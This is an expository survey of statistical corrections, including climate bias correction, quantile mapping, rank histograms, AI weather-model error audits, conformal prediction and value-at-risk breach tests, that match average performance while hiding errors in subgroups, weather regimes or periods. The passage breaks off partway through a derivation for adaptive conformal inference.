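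*Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) argues more broadly for finding out why a model is wrong for a group before correcting it. One of its examples is the Framingham model of heart disease, which overestimated the risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, and underestimated it for Indigenous Australians. Researchers recalibrated the model by substituting each population's average risk factors and disease rate, without discussing the cause of the errors. Whether such a correction helps can depend on that cause. If a group's recorded disease rate is low because doctors miss many cases, matching the scores to that rate makes the missed cases harder to find.

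## Weather and climate models: corrections that match the average and miss the regime

Errors in different kinds of weather can cancel just as errors for different groups of patients do. Suppose a climate model is 2 degrees too warm on cloudy days and 2 degrees too cold on clear days:

| | Real mean | Model mean | Bias (model − real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy days | 14°C | 16°C | +2 |
| Clear days | 16°C | 14°C | −2 |
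| All days, if 50% are cloudy | 15°C | 15°C | 0 |
| All days, if 80% are cloudy | 14.4°C | 15.6°C | +1.2 |

Suppose a model is 2 degrees too warm on cloudy days and 2 degrees too cold on clear days. When the two are equally common, the mean bias is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing and the model is still 2 degrees off in both kinds of weather. The error appears in the average only when the mix of weather changes. If 80% of days become cloudy, the bias is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 degrees. If cloudy days are actually 2 degrees cooler than clear days, the model also gets the direction of the change wrong, because its mean rises by 0.6 degrees while the real mean falls by 0.6.

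Subtracting 2 degrees on cloudy days and adding 2 on clear days would remove the bias whatever the mix of cloudy and clear days. But this requires the analyst to know which kinds of weather matter, and the model to simulate each on the right share of days.

### Quantile mapping

Mean correction shifts every value by the same amount. Quantile mapping corrects the whole distribution by replacing each simulated value with the observed value of the same rank:

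x′ = F_obs⁻¹(F_mod(x))

Here F_mod(x) is the share of simulated values at or below x during a reference period, and F_obs is the same function for the observations. The method works as follows:

1. Collect simulated and observed values for one place over the reference period.
2. For a simulated value x, find the share of simulated values at or below it.
3. Find the observed value that has the same share of observations at or below it, and use that value instead of x.
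4. Apply the same map to simulations of the future, on the assumption that it does not change over time.

If 12 mm of rain is the 90th percentile in the model and 20 mm is the 90th percentile in the observations, the map turns 12 mm into 20 mm.

Like isotonic regression, quantile mapping gives a curve that never falls and takes only the model's output. The difference is in the fitting. Isotonic regression pairs each score with its own outcome, while quantile mapping sorts the two lists separately and so discards the information about which value belonged to which day. Corrected values can therefore have exactly the right distribution and still fall on the wrong days:

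| Day | Observed rain (mm) | Model (mm) | After quantile mapping (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

The corrected rainfall has the same mean, maximum and number of dry days as the observations, but the average absolute error has grown from 7.6 mm to 12 mm. Isotonic regression would have given all five days the same value, 7 mm, which would have shown that higher model values did not mean more rain.

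If every cloudy or clear day in the example above has the mean temperature of its type, quantile mapping leaves the simulated temperatures unchanged. The real and simulated temperatures both consist of equal numbers of 14s and 16s, so their distributions match. Quantile mapping would work if cloudy days were really 10°C and clear days 20°C, and the model gave 12°C and 18°C. It would then change 12°C to 10°C and 18°C to 20°C, because each simulated temperature would correspond to one kind of weather.

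That link between value and weather may change as the climate warms. In *Towards process-informed bias correction of climate change simulations*, Maraun, Shepherd and colleagues (2017) point out that 25°C might mean a rare sunny day in today's climate but an overcast, rainy one in a warmer climate. The map would apply the sunny-day correction to both.

### How a correction can conceal errors in a model's physics

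A free-running climate simulation produces its own sequence of weather, so analysts can't compare it with observations day by day, as forecasters can with a weather forecast. Its weather for 3 March 1995, for example, doesn't correspond to the real weather on that date. Analysts can compare only long-term statistics. They usually fit the correction on one period and check that the corrected statistics match the observations in another.

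Maraun and colleagues show how little this check proves by applying it to an absurd correction. They mapped simulated daily temperatures from the Southern Ocean to observed winter rainfall in central Europe, on the exact opposite side of the globe. The "corrected" temperatures gave a reasonable pattern of average and heavy rainfall, even in the period not used for fitting. Around Venice, mean rainfall rose by 28% between the two periods while the Southern Ocean temperature fell by 0.29 degrees, yet the corrected and observed distributions still matched reasonably well.

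A little algebra explains this for mean correction. Let M₁ and O₁ be the simulated and observed means in the fitting period, and M₂ and O₂ the means in the test period. The bias that remains after correction is

(M₂ − O₂) − (M₁ − O₁) = (M₂ − M₁) − (O₂ − O₁)

The result of cross-validating a bias correction depends only on how much the simulated and observed means changed between the calibration and validation periods, not on whether the model simulates the right processes. If neither mean changed much, almost any series passes. A sensible correction can fail if natural variation happens to change the two means by different amounts. Maraun and Widmann (2018) make the case against this check analytically and with a modelling example in *Cross-validation of bias-corrected climate simulations is misleading*.

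A correction can match the overall distribution of rainfall and still put the extremes in the wrong periods. One climate model simulates El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, reasonably well but does not reproduce the clusters of extreme rainfall that El Niño brings to Peru. Quantile mapping corrects the distribution of the model's rainfall for Peru, but the extremes still do not cluster in El Niño periods. An analyst can see the problem by plotting the corrected rainfall over time or by evaluating El Niño periods separately.

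Quantile mapping can partly correct errors in simulated dry spells. Climate models often simulate drizzle on too many days, and quantile mapping turns the least wet of those days into dry ones. This makes simulated dry spells of up to about 20 days more realistic. But models also simulate too few of the persistent high-pressure systems that cause longer spells, and removing drizzle does not create such systems. In some places the corrected output still misses the long spells, and in others the correction joins short spells into ones that last too long.

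A corrected model can also get the relation between neighbouring places wrong. In California's Central Valley, cold air sometimes settles on the valley floor and leaves it colder than the mountains above. After correction, a coarse model has the right average difference of 2 degrees between a valley site and a nearby mountain site. But the difference is almost the same every day, so the model misses the days when the valley is colder.

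#### When the correction makes the regimes or the trend worse

A model can also simulate each kind of weather correctly but get its frequency wrong. Maraun and colleagues cite evidence that correction can then increase the errors for particular wind patterns. Suppose winter days with westerly winds average 8°C and those with easterly winds average 0°C, both in reality and in the model. Half of the real days are westerly, but three quarters of the simulated ones are, so the model's mean is 6°C instead of 4°C. Subtracting the 2-degree bias corrects the mean but makes both kinds of day 2 degrees too cold.

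Their most serious example concerns a projected change. One model puts the Atlantic storm track so far south that its peak winter rainfall in western Europe is about 20 degrees of latitude too far south. As the climate warms, the model's storm track moves north. A mean correction reduces rainfall in southern Europe and increases it farther north until the present-day pattern matches the observations perfectly. But applying the same correction to the future simulation turns the northward shift in rainfall into a southward one. A likely reason is that the model adds rain just north of its own misplaced track, in an area that is still south of the real track. In a model with a smaller storm track error, the corrected rainfall moves north, as it should.

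Maraun and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate what can go wrong, so the cases don't show how often published projections have such errors.

#### The case for correcting anyway

Researchers who study the effects of climate change often cannot use uncorrected simulations. *A novel bias correction methodology for climate impact simulations* (2016) describes their biases as an obstacle to any straightforward assessment of impacts. If a crop suffers damage above 35°C and a simulation is 3°C too cold, a crop model will miss all the damage that occurs between 35°C and 38°C. Correcting the mean solves that problem if the error is similar on all hot days.

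Some climate scientists also argue that quantile mapping can improve a projected trend, because if a model's error depends on temperature, a correction that depends on temperature should apply to future warming too. Maraun and colleagues accept this only where the errors in day-to-day variation also apply to long-term change, and they think analysts must establish this from the physics in each case. In their example from the mountains of California, a detailed regional model simulates extra warming at high elevations, where melting snow exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. A coarse global model lacks this pattern. Correcting the global model with a method that preserves its trend doesn't add the pattern, and standard quantile mapping changes the trend unsystematically.

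They still consider correction justified in principle because the biases are so severe. They recommend discarding climate models that misrepresent the processes behind the regional climate, then correcting the output of the rest. They also suggest making corrections depend on the state of the weather or the land. For example, the correction for summer temperature could depend on simulated soil moisture, because dry soil heats up faster. The correction would then use information about the regime that temperature alone may not contain.

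### Why a flat rank histogram is not enough

Weather forecasters have a better test than climate scientists because they can match each forecast with an observation. To express uncertainty, they run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The set of runs is an ensemble, and each run is a member. The standard check on an ensemble is the rank histogram:

1. For each forecast, sort the members from lowest to highest.
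2. Find the position of the observation in that order. With 50 members, there are 51 possible positions.
3. Count how often each position occurs over all forecasts.

If the observation behaves like one more member of the ensemble, each position is equally likely and the histogram is flat. For a forecast given as a continuous distribution, the equivalent of the rank is the probability integral transform (PIT), F(y), which is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the observed value y. If forecasts are right, a tenth of PIT values should lie between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on.

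Forecasters usually take a flat histogram as a sign of reliability. But Hamill warned in 2001, in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, that unreliable ensembles can also produce one. The cloudy and clear days show how this can happen. Suppose real temperatures spread evenly over a range of 4 degrees on each kind of day. The forecast ranges also have the right width but the wrong centres:

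| | Real temperatures | Forecast range | Forecast range after doubling its width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy days | 12–16°C | 14–18°C | 12–20°C |
| Clear days | 14–18°C | 12–16°C | 10–18°C |

With the original forecasts, half of the observations on cloudy days fall below the whole forecast range, and half of those on clear days fall above it. Over all days, a quarter fall below and a quarter above, which gives a U-shaped histogram. Forecasters commonly read this shape as a sign that the ensemble's spread is too small. If they respond by doubling the width of every forecast, the observations fall as follows:

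| Part of the forecast range | Cloudy days | Clear days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Second quarter | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Third quarter | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Highest quarter | 0% | 50% | 25% |

The histogram for all days is now exactly flat, but the forecasts are still centred 2 degrees too high on cloudy days and 2 degrees too low on clear ones. The correction has removed the only visible sign of those errors. Separate histograms for cloudy and clear days would show them.

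A flat histogram also does not mean that a forecast is informative. Issuing the long-term distribution of temperatures every day would produce one, as long as the climate does not change. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery therefore argued in 2007 that forecasts should be as sharp (narrow) as possible while remaining calibrated.

Reliable forecasts can also be mistaken for unreliable ones, because, as *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) notes, their histograms are not always flat. The paper shows that correlations over time and between ensemble members affect the shape, and describes a way to filter them out, tested on temperature and wind forecasts for 90 stations in the United States.

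### Machine-learned corrections

A neural network can use much more information than a single simulated value, so it can in principle learn a different correction for each kind of weather. In *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model*, Kwa, Clark and colleagues (2022) used one to correct a climate model while it ran. The model had a grid spacing of 200 km, too coarse to represent individual storms. Their reference was a simulation with 3 km spacing, which requires too much computing to run for more than a year or two.

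They first ran the coarse model while continually pulling it towards the detailed one, a technique called nudging. For a quantity a, such as temperature, the pull was

−(a − ā) / τ

where ā is the detailed model's value averaged over the coarse grid and τ is three hours. If the coarse model was 0.3 degrees too warm, the pull cooled it by 0.1 degrees per hour. They trained networks to predict the pull on temperature and humidity from the state of the air above each grid point. Other networks predicted the radiation that reached the surface. Then they let the coarse model run freely for a year, with the networks correcting it at every time step.

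The table compares rainfall in the coarse and detailed models, in millimetres per day. The ranges cover four versions of the networks, which differed only in their random starting points.

| | Mean bias: no correction | Mean bias: with networks | Typical error (RMSE): no correction | Typical error (RMSE): with networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | −0.45 | 0.05 to 0.26 | 1.71 | 1.29 to 1.55 |
| Ocean | +0.40 | −0.07 to −0.01 | 2.05 | 1.64 to 1.79 |
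| Globe | +0.13 | −0.05 to 0.04 | 1.91 | 1.51 to 1.67 |

The uncorrected model's global rainfall bias of 0.13 was small partly because too little rain over land offset too much over the ocean. The networks reduced the errors in both places, which a uniform adjustment to rainfall could not have done. Errors in the pattern of land temperature also fell, by 6% to 25%. But from December to February, two of the four versions matched the uncorrected model on land temperature or did worse.

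The corrected simulations also had new errors elsewhere. The air over the tropical rain belts was too dry by the equivalent of up to 10 mm of water. The Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, was too weak. The corrected simulations also produced too little extreme rainfall in the tropics, whereas the original model had produced too much. Kwa and colleagues describe the new biases as comparable in size to the old ones. Correcting the winds as well caused temperature errors that grew within a week and eventually made the simulation break down.

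#### Correcting the output instead

Networks that correct a model while it runs can cause problems because each correction changes the conditions on which the next one depends. Correcting the finished simulation avoids this feedback but makes training harder, because two simulations of a chaotic atmosphere soon diverge and the analyst cannot match them day by day. Quantile mapping avoids this difficulty by matching only distributions. Some neural networks match a wider set of statistics, but Barthel Sorensen, Charalampopoulos and colleagues (2024) point out that this does not guarantee realistic sequences of weather. Such networks also cannot learn reliable statistics for events that are rare in the training data.

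*A non-intrusive machine learning framework for debiasing long-time coarse resolution climate simulations* proposes a method that nudges the coarse model towards a record of past weather during training only. This keeps the simulation close enough to the real sequence of weather to compare the two directly, while leaving most of the model's errors in place. The network learns to turn the nudged simulation into the real weather, and the researchers then apply it to free-running simulations. After training on eight years of data, it reduced the error in the 36-year average transport of water vapour by 51%. That average is a demanding test of how winds and moisture vary together, but errors in different kinds of weather can still cancel in it.

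A later version tests whether such a correction works in a different climate. *GEN²* (Wang, Barthel Sorensen and Sapsis, 2025) replaces the coarse climate model with a fast statistical emulator that generates weather from the global mean temperature, then corrects the emulator's output with a neural network. Both were trained on one simulation of a very-high-emissions scenario. They were then used to predict, for that scenario and three with lower emissions, the temperature fluctuation that only 2.5% of values exceed in each place. The typical error was below 0.5 degrees in every scenario.

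The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than predicting the real future. The reference data came from a climate model, so any errors in that model's physics count as correct. The lower-emission scenarios also involve less warming than the one used for training. And the researchers measured fluctuations around the known average climate, so the result does not cover errors in the average.

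Other methods try to infer the regime. In *Deconfounding Multi-Cause Latent Confounders*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) assume that unrecorded influences, such as large-scale wind patterns, affect several weather variables at once. One network estimates these influences from the recent history of both the simulation and the observations, and a second uses them to predict a correction for rainfall. They report that the corrected rainfall is more accurate, but a better overall score does not show that the estimated influences correspond to real weather regimes.

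#### Opposite errors in different regions

For short-range forecasts, there is clearer evidence that a flexible correction can reduce both positive and negative errors. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How to systematically develop an effective AI-based bias correction model?*, trained a network on maps of temperature forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The network takes the whole sequence of maps as input, so its correction can depend on location and how the weather is developing.

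The original forecasts averaged 2.3 degrees too cold in parts of East Asia and the Americas and 2.5 degrees too warm in parts of Africa. The correction reduced these errors to 0.7 and 1.7 degrees. Over the whole globe, it reduced the typical error by up to 20%, but readers cannot tell from that figure how much less it helped in Africa. The researchers tested the correction on five years spaced a decade apart and trained it on the years between them, so the results provide little evidence of how it would perform in a warmer climate.

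They also applied their method to forecasts from FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and improved its skill by about 10%. So a model that learns directly from weather data can still have consistent errors that a later correction can remove.

### AI weather models by country, income and surface

AI weather models learn from past data, usually by minimising an error averaged over the whole globe. Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, built a software package that calculates the error separately for 231 countries and territories, 23 world regions, four national income levels, and land and water. They applied it to published forecasts for 2020 from six models: GraphCast, Keisler, Pangu-Weather, Spherical CNN, FuXi and NeuralGCM. They describe no correction applied to these forecasts after training, so the differences in error they found are evidence about the models themselves rather than about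 post-hoc correction.

For each grouping, the table gives the difference in degrees between the largest and smallest typical error among the groups, for temperatures roughly 1.5 km above sea level.

| Grouping | GraphCast: 3 days ahead | 7 days | 10 days | FuXi: 3 days ahead | 7 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country or territory | 1.07 | 2.86 | 4.51 | 1.13 | 2.64 | 3.91 |
| National income | 0.21 | 1.37 | 2.06 | 0.21 | 1.16 | 1.60 |
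| Land or water | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The gaps between countries were large and grew with lead time. GraphCast did better over land in the first few days and better over water by the ninth. The gap between land and water almost disappeared at seven days as it changed direction, so a test at that point alone would have suggested that the surface made no difference.

In forecasts two or more days ahead, all six models had larger errors in richer countries, which Masi and Balestriero call a bias against high-income countries. Geography is a more likely explanation than bias in the models. Many rich countries lie in the middle latitudes, where temperature varies much more from day to day than in the tropics, so equally good forecasts have larger errors there. Dividing each error by that of a simple forecast, such as the seasonal average for the place, would help to distinguish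 a poor model from weather that is hard to predict.

The measure also combines consistent bias with random error. A local correction can fix a model's temperatures in one country if they are always 2 degrees too high. If they are 2 degrees too high half the time and 2 degrees too low the other half, the typical error is the same, but no shift will help. To decide whether to correct the forecasts, an analyst also needs the signed errors.

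### Record-breaking heat

Extreme heat is a rare but important regime, and researchers disagree about how well AI models predict it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues (2026), which found that AI models underestimate how often heat records occur and how extreme they are. The earlier study compared single-forecast AI models with a single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physical model.

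Wessel and colleagues object that the two kinds of forecast have different aims. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If 30°C and 40°C are equally likely, its best forecast is 35°C, while a single physical run may give something close to 40°C. The AI forecast will be too low whenever the 40°C heatwave occurs, even if the model has estimated the probabilities perfectly. Comparing ensembles avoids this problem, because an ensemble can include both outcomes.

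They therefore compared two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with ECMWF's physical ensemble, the IFS, on forecasts over land for all of 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it was above the highest value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour.

They used the AI forecasts without any later correction and tested the IFS both with and without one. The correction, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution that has the following mean and variance:

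mean = a + b·m + a seasonal term

variance = γ + δ·s²

where m and s² are the mean and variance of the original ensemble. The researchers fitted the coefficients separately for each grid point and each forecast length, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The correction can therefore differ between places and seasons. But at any one place and date, two days with the same ensemble mean and variance get the same correction, even if one is calm and clear and the other windy.

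The table shows results mainly for forecasts three days ahead. The second column uses the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier score over all possible temperature thresholds. The next two columns show the number of events that occurred divided by the number forecast, so a value above 1 means the forecasts predicted too few events. The last column covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

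| Ensemble | Improvement in overall score over the IFS | Observed ÷ forecast, hottest 10% | Observed ÷ forecast, records | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS, uncorrected | – | 1.14 | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| IFS with EMOS | 14% | 0.89 | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen, uncorrected | 17% | 0.94–0.96 | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2, uncorrected | 25% | close to 1 | 0.97 | 9–17% |

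For every 100 record temperatures that occurred, the uncorrected IFS had forecast about 68, and the IFS corrected with EMOS about 139. Over all days, however, the corrected forecasts appeared well calibrated in a PIT histogram. Wessel and colleagues think the normal distribution gives too much probability to record temperatures.

The correction still made record forecasts better overall, improving their Brier score by 14% over the uncorrected IFS and greatly reducing the share of records that no ensemble member reached. The AI ensembles improved the score more, by 21% for WeatherGen and 24% for WeatherNext2. A forecaster choosing between the two IFS versions should prefer the corrected one, but should not assume its probabilities for records are accurate.

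These advantages varied by region. EMOS improved the Brier score for extreme heat by only 2% to 3% in Africa. WeatherGen's advantage for records fell to 1% or 2% in Australia and the southern middle latitudes, while WeatherNext2 kept an advantage of 9% to 12%.

The results also depend on which temperature dataset is used as the reference. The main comparison used ECMWF's own operational estimate of conditions at the start of each forecast, which contained 795,818 record temperatures in 2022. ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI models no longer consistently performed better, and the IFS had better Brier scores for records three days ahead.

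Observations from 5,778 weather stations supported the main result. WeatherNext2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% twelve hours later, compared with 7% and 16% for WeatherGen. But about half the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, and 62% to 63% were hotter than every member of the IFS. Both shares are much higher than against ECMWF's own estimates, probably in part because a forecast for a whole grid cell smooths out local extremes.

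## Prediction intervals that hold on average but fail for some inputs or periods

The range of forecasts in a weather ensemble is an informal prediction interval, and it missed about half of the record temperatures at weather stations. Conformal prediction is a post-hoc correction that works with any model and guarantees the coverage of its intervals, which is the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value. However, the guarantee holds only on average over all cases.

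The simplest version is split conformal prediction. For a target coverage of 90%, it has four steps:

1. Fit a model on one part of the labelled data.
2. Compute the absolute error of the model's prediction for each of the n held-out cases.
3. Sort these errors and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, give the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

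With 99 held-out cases, q is the 90th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the errors, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than q. This holds whatever the quality of the model or the shape of its errors, though a poor model gets wide intervals. It requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out and new cases is equally likely.

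The method gives every case the same q, however hard it is to predict. If the intervals cover 95% of the cases in four fifths of the population and 70% in the rest, average coverage is exactly on target: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. When errors follow a normal distribution, this happens if the errors in the hard fifth are about 1.9 times as large as elsewhere:

| | Spread of errors | Half-width, shared q | Coverage | Half-width, separate q | Coverage |
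|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases (80%) | 1.00 | 1.96 | 95% | 1.64 | 90% |
| Hard cases (20%) | 1.89 | 1.96 | 70% | 3.11 | 90% |
| All cases | – | 1.96 | 90% | 1.94 | 90% |

Separate widths would fix the failure without making the intervals wider on average. The difficulty is to know which cases are hard.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a predicted range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Her intervals can have 95% coverage on average and be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they cover more than 95% of the older ones. A patient would prefer conditional coverage, which means 95% coverage among people with exactly the same recorded features.

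Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If a method promises conditional coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input that has no exact repeats. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a patient whose exact combination of features appears nowhere in the data.
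2. Imagine a second population that differs from the first only for patients almost identical to this one, all of whom have the outcome y. Make this set of patients so small that the data almost certainly include none of them.
3. The data then look the same in both populations, so the method gives the same intervals. To keep its promise in the second population, those intervals must contain y with a probability of about 95%.
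4. The value of y was arbitrary, so every number, however extreme, must have about a 95% chance of being in the interval. The expected length is the sum of these chances along the whole number line, which is infinite.

The result does not apply if every feature has only a few possible values, as sex and blood group do, because the data then contain many patients with identical features. Barber and colleagues also point out that a useless method can achieve the promised coverage by returning all possible numbers with 95% probability and an empty set otherwise.

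A natural compromise is to require 95% coverage only in groups that make up at least a tenth of the population. Intervals that cover 99.5% of all cases meet this requirement, because even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the population, the miss rate there is 5%. With normal errors, however, 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee has to hold for every group of at least this size.

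Some assumptions about the data allow guarantees for individual inputs. If similar patients have similar distributions of outcomes, an analyst can use nearby cases to learn about a patient who has no exact match. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) uses local conditions of this kind to derive a lower limit on coverage at a chosen input. An analyst who relies on such a limit has to judge whether the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly near that input.

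### Coverage by group and over chosen shifts

The impossibility result concerns all groups at once, so an analyst can avoid it by choosing some groups in advance. If these groups do not overlap, the analyst can run split conformal prediction separately in each, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction.

Small groups are a problem because a finite interval with 90% coverage requires at least nine held-out cases per group. With eight, the rule would need the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the interval is infinite. With nine, the rule uses the largest error, and coverage is 90% only on average over the samples the analyst might have drawn. In about 13% of those samples, true coverage would be below 80%. With 99 cases, true coverage typically varies by only about 3 percentage points between samples.

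For overlapping groups, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from an equation. Let I be 1 if the interval contains the true value and 0 otherwise, and let α be the target miss rate. Conditional coverage holds exactly when

E[f(X) · (I − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function f of the input. No method can guarantee this for all functions, but one can guarantee it for a chosen family of them. If f is 1 for every case, the equation requires average coverage. If f is 1 for patients under 25 and 0 for everyone else, it requires coverage in that group. If f rises with age, it requires coverage in a population with more old people than the original one. The last kind of guarantee protects against chosen shifts in the mix of inputs, but not against a change in the outcomes of patients with the same features.

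The method replaces q with a threshold g(x) that depends on the input and is a weighted sum of the chosen functions. It fits the weights by minimising the pinball loss, where s is the absolute error of a case:

loss = (1 − α)(s − g(x)) if s is at least g(x), or α(g(x) − s) if it is below

With α = 0.1, the fit penalizes a threshold that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Minimizing the total penalty makes the sum of f(x) · (I − (1 − α)) over the fitting cases zero for each chosen function f, apart from cases exactly on the threshold. Here I is 1 if a case's error is within the threshold and 0 otherwise. Platt scaling meets its two conditions in the same way, but here the analyst chooses which sums must be zero. Since the new case's outcome is unknown, the method adds the case to the fit with each possible value in turn and keeps the values whose errors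 do not exceed the resulting threshold.

For K groups and n held-out cases, coverage in a group with a share w of the population is at least the target, 1 − α. If the errors vary continuously, it is at most 1 − α + K / ((n + 1)w). With a 90% target, 20 groups and 10,000 cases, coverage in a group that makes up a tenth of the population is between 90% and 92%. With 2,000 cases, the upper limit is almost 100%, so the intervals could be much too wide. The guarantee covers only the average within each group, so misses can still be concentrated in one part of a group. It corresponds to matching each group's mean score rather than to multicalibration.

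Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on predictions of violent crime rates in US communities. They used 650 communities to fit the model, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing, and repeated the test on 200 random splits. They aimed for 90% coverage when communities were weighted by their share of Black, White, Hispanic or Asian residents. Their method achieved this for all four weightings, while split conformal prediction achieved it only on average over all communities.

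The intervals were not required to have exact coverage by age or income, and they covered too few of the older communities and too many of the richer ones. But the method also estimates coverage near a chosen input, and at the two inputs examined closely, the estimates matched the coverage in the test data. A user would therefore have known about these failures in advance.

#### Rare subgroups in Alzheimer's disease

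*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) gives an example in which correcting each subgroup separately made coverage worse. The intervals were for the progression of Alzheimer's disease, and the subgroups were defined by diagnosis and by APOE, a gene that affects the risk of the disease. The widths below are relative to a single width fitted to pooled data.

| Method, fitted separately in each fold of the data | High-risk subgroups with too little coverage | Median relative width |
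|---|---|---|
| One width for everyone | 44% | 1.1 |
| One width per subgroup (Mondrian) | 71% | 0.95 |

In one rare subgroup, the Mondrian interval was a fifth as wide as the pooled interval, probably because fitting separately in each fold (a subset of the data) left too few cases to estimate the width. The two percentages also depend on how far coverage must fall below the target to count as too low, since chance alone would put many small subgroups slightly below it.

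The paper's method widens the intervals mainly for subgroups with unusually large errors. It matched the coverage of Gibbs and colleagues' method with intervals up to about 35% narrower in the clinical subgroups. Another extension, *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025), allows groups that overlap, depend on the outcome as well as the input, or have uncertain membership.

When nobody has specified which groups to compare, an analyst can check whether misses are predictable. If conditional coverage is exactly 90%, the chance of a miss is 10% at every input, so no classifier can predict misses better than a constant forecast of 10%. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) uses this check with logistic regression as the classifier. Beating the constant forecast on new data is evidence of uneven coverage, but failing to beat it doesn't rule out uneven coverage, because the classifier may be too simple to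 detect it. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) instead estimates the variance of coverage across inputs by averaging hits and misses over neighbouring cases.

### The right number of breaches at the wrong times

Misses can also cluster in time, a problem banks have long had to watch for. A bank's value at risk (VaR) is a loss it should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%, and each day it does so is a breach. Regulators and banks traditionally count the breaches, using Kupiec's 1995 test or the Basel Committee's traffic-light system, which raises a bank's capital requirement if it has too many breaches in a year. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) notes that these counts don't show whether breaches cluster, although several unexpected losses in a row can quickly use up a bank's capital.

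Christoffersen (1998) objected in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* that most researchers tested only the overall rate of misses, even when the size of the errors clearly changed over time. He separated two requirements: misses should occur at the stated rate, and a miss today should not change the chance of a miss tomorrow.

The test of the second requirement compares two descriptions of the same days. One uses a single breach probability π. The other uses a probability π₀ for days that follow a day without a breach and π₁ for days that follow a breach. The statistic is

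LR_ind = 2 · [log L(π₀, π₁) − log L(π)]

where L is the probability of the observed sequence under each description, with the probabilities set to their observed rates.

Suppose a bank with a 1% limit has three breaches in 250 days, all in a row. The expected number is 2.5, so the count is almost perfect, and Kupiec's statistic is only 0.09. A value above 3.84 would be significant at the 5% level. For the independence test, there are 249 pairs of consecutive days:

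| | Breach the next day | No breach the next day | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a day without a breach | 1 | 245 | 0.4% |
| After a breach | 2 | 1 | 66.7% |
| All pairs | 3 | 246 | 1.2% |

The two log-likelihoods are −8.41 and −16.24, so the statistic is about 15.7, far above the critical value of 3.84. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of both requirements, with a critical value of 5.99.

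The 66.7% rate comes from only three days, and the value of 3.84 is a large-sample approximation. The conclusion in this example doesn't depend on that approximation, because if three breaches fell at random among 250 days, the chance that all three would be consecutive is about 1 in 10,000.

More seriously, the test can miss obvious clusters in small samples. If the three breaches fell on the Monday, Wednesday and Friday of one week, no breach would directly follow another and the statistic would be 0.07, the same as for breaches months apart. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found that the test is also unsuitable when volatility follows a regular cycle, as it does within a trading day. They considered a modified version and a regression-based test. Regression tests can check whether anything known beforehand, such as recent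 volatility, predicts the next breach.

Breaches often cluster when the loss limit does not change with market conditions. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) tested six ways of setting a constant limit for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. At the 5% loss limit, all six failed the independence test on new data because the breaches were concentrated in a period of high volatility. Even models designed to represent calm and volatile regimes failed, since the limit stayed the same every day.

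### Adaptive conformal inference

Split conformal prediction has the same problem when markets change, because a crisis breaks exchangeability. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the intervals after each outcome. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), keeps a working miss rate α_t and builds each interval from the past errors so as to miss at that rate. It then updates the working rate:

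α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

where α is the target miss rate, err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and their choice of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises the rate by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates:

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ · Σ(α − err_t)

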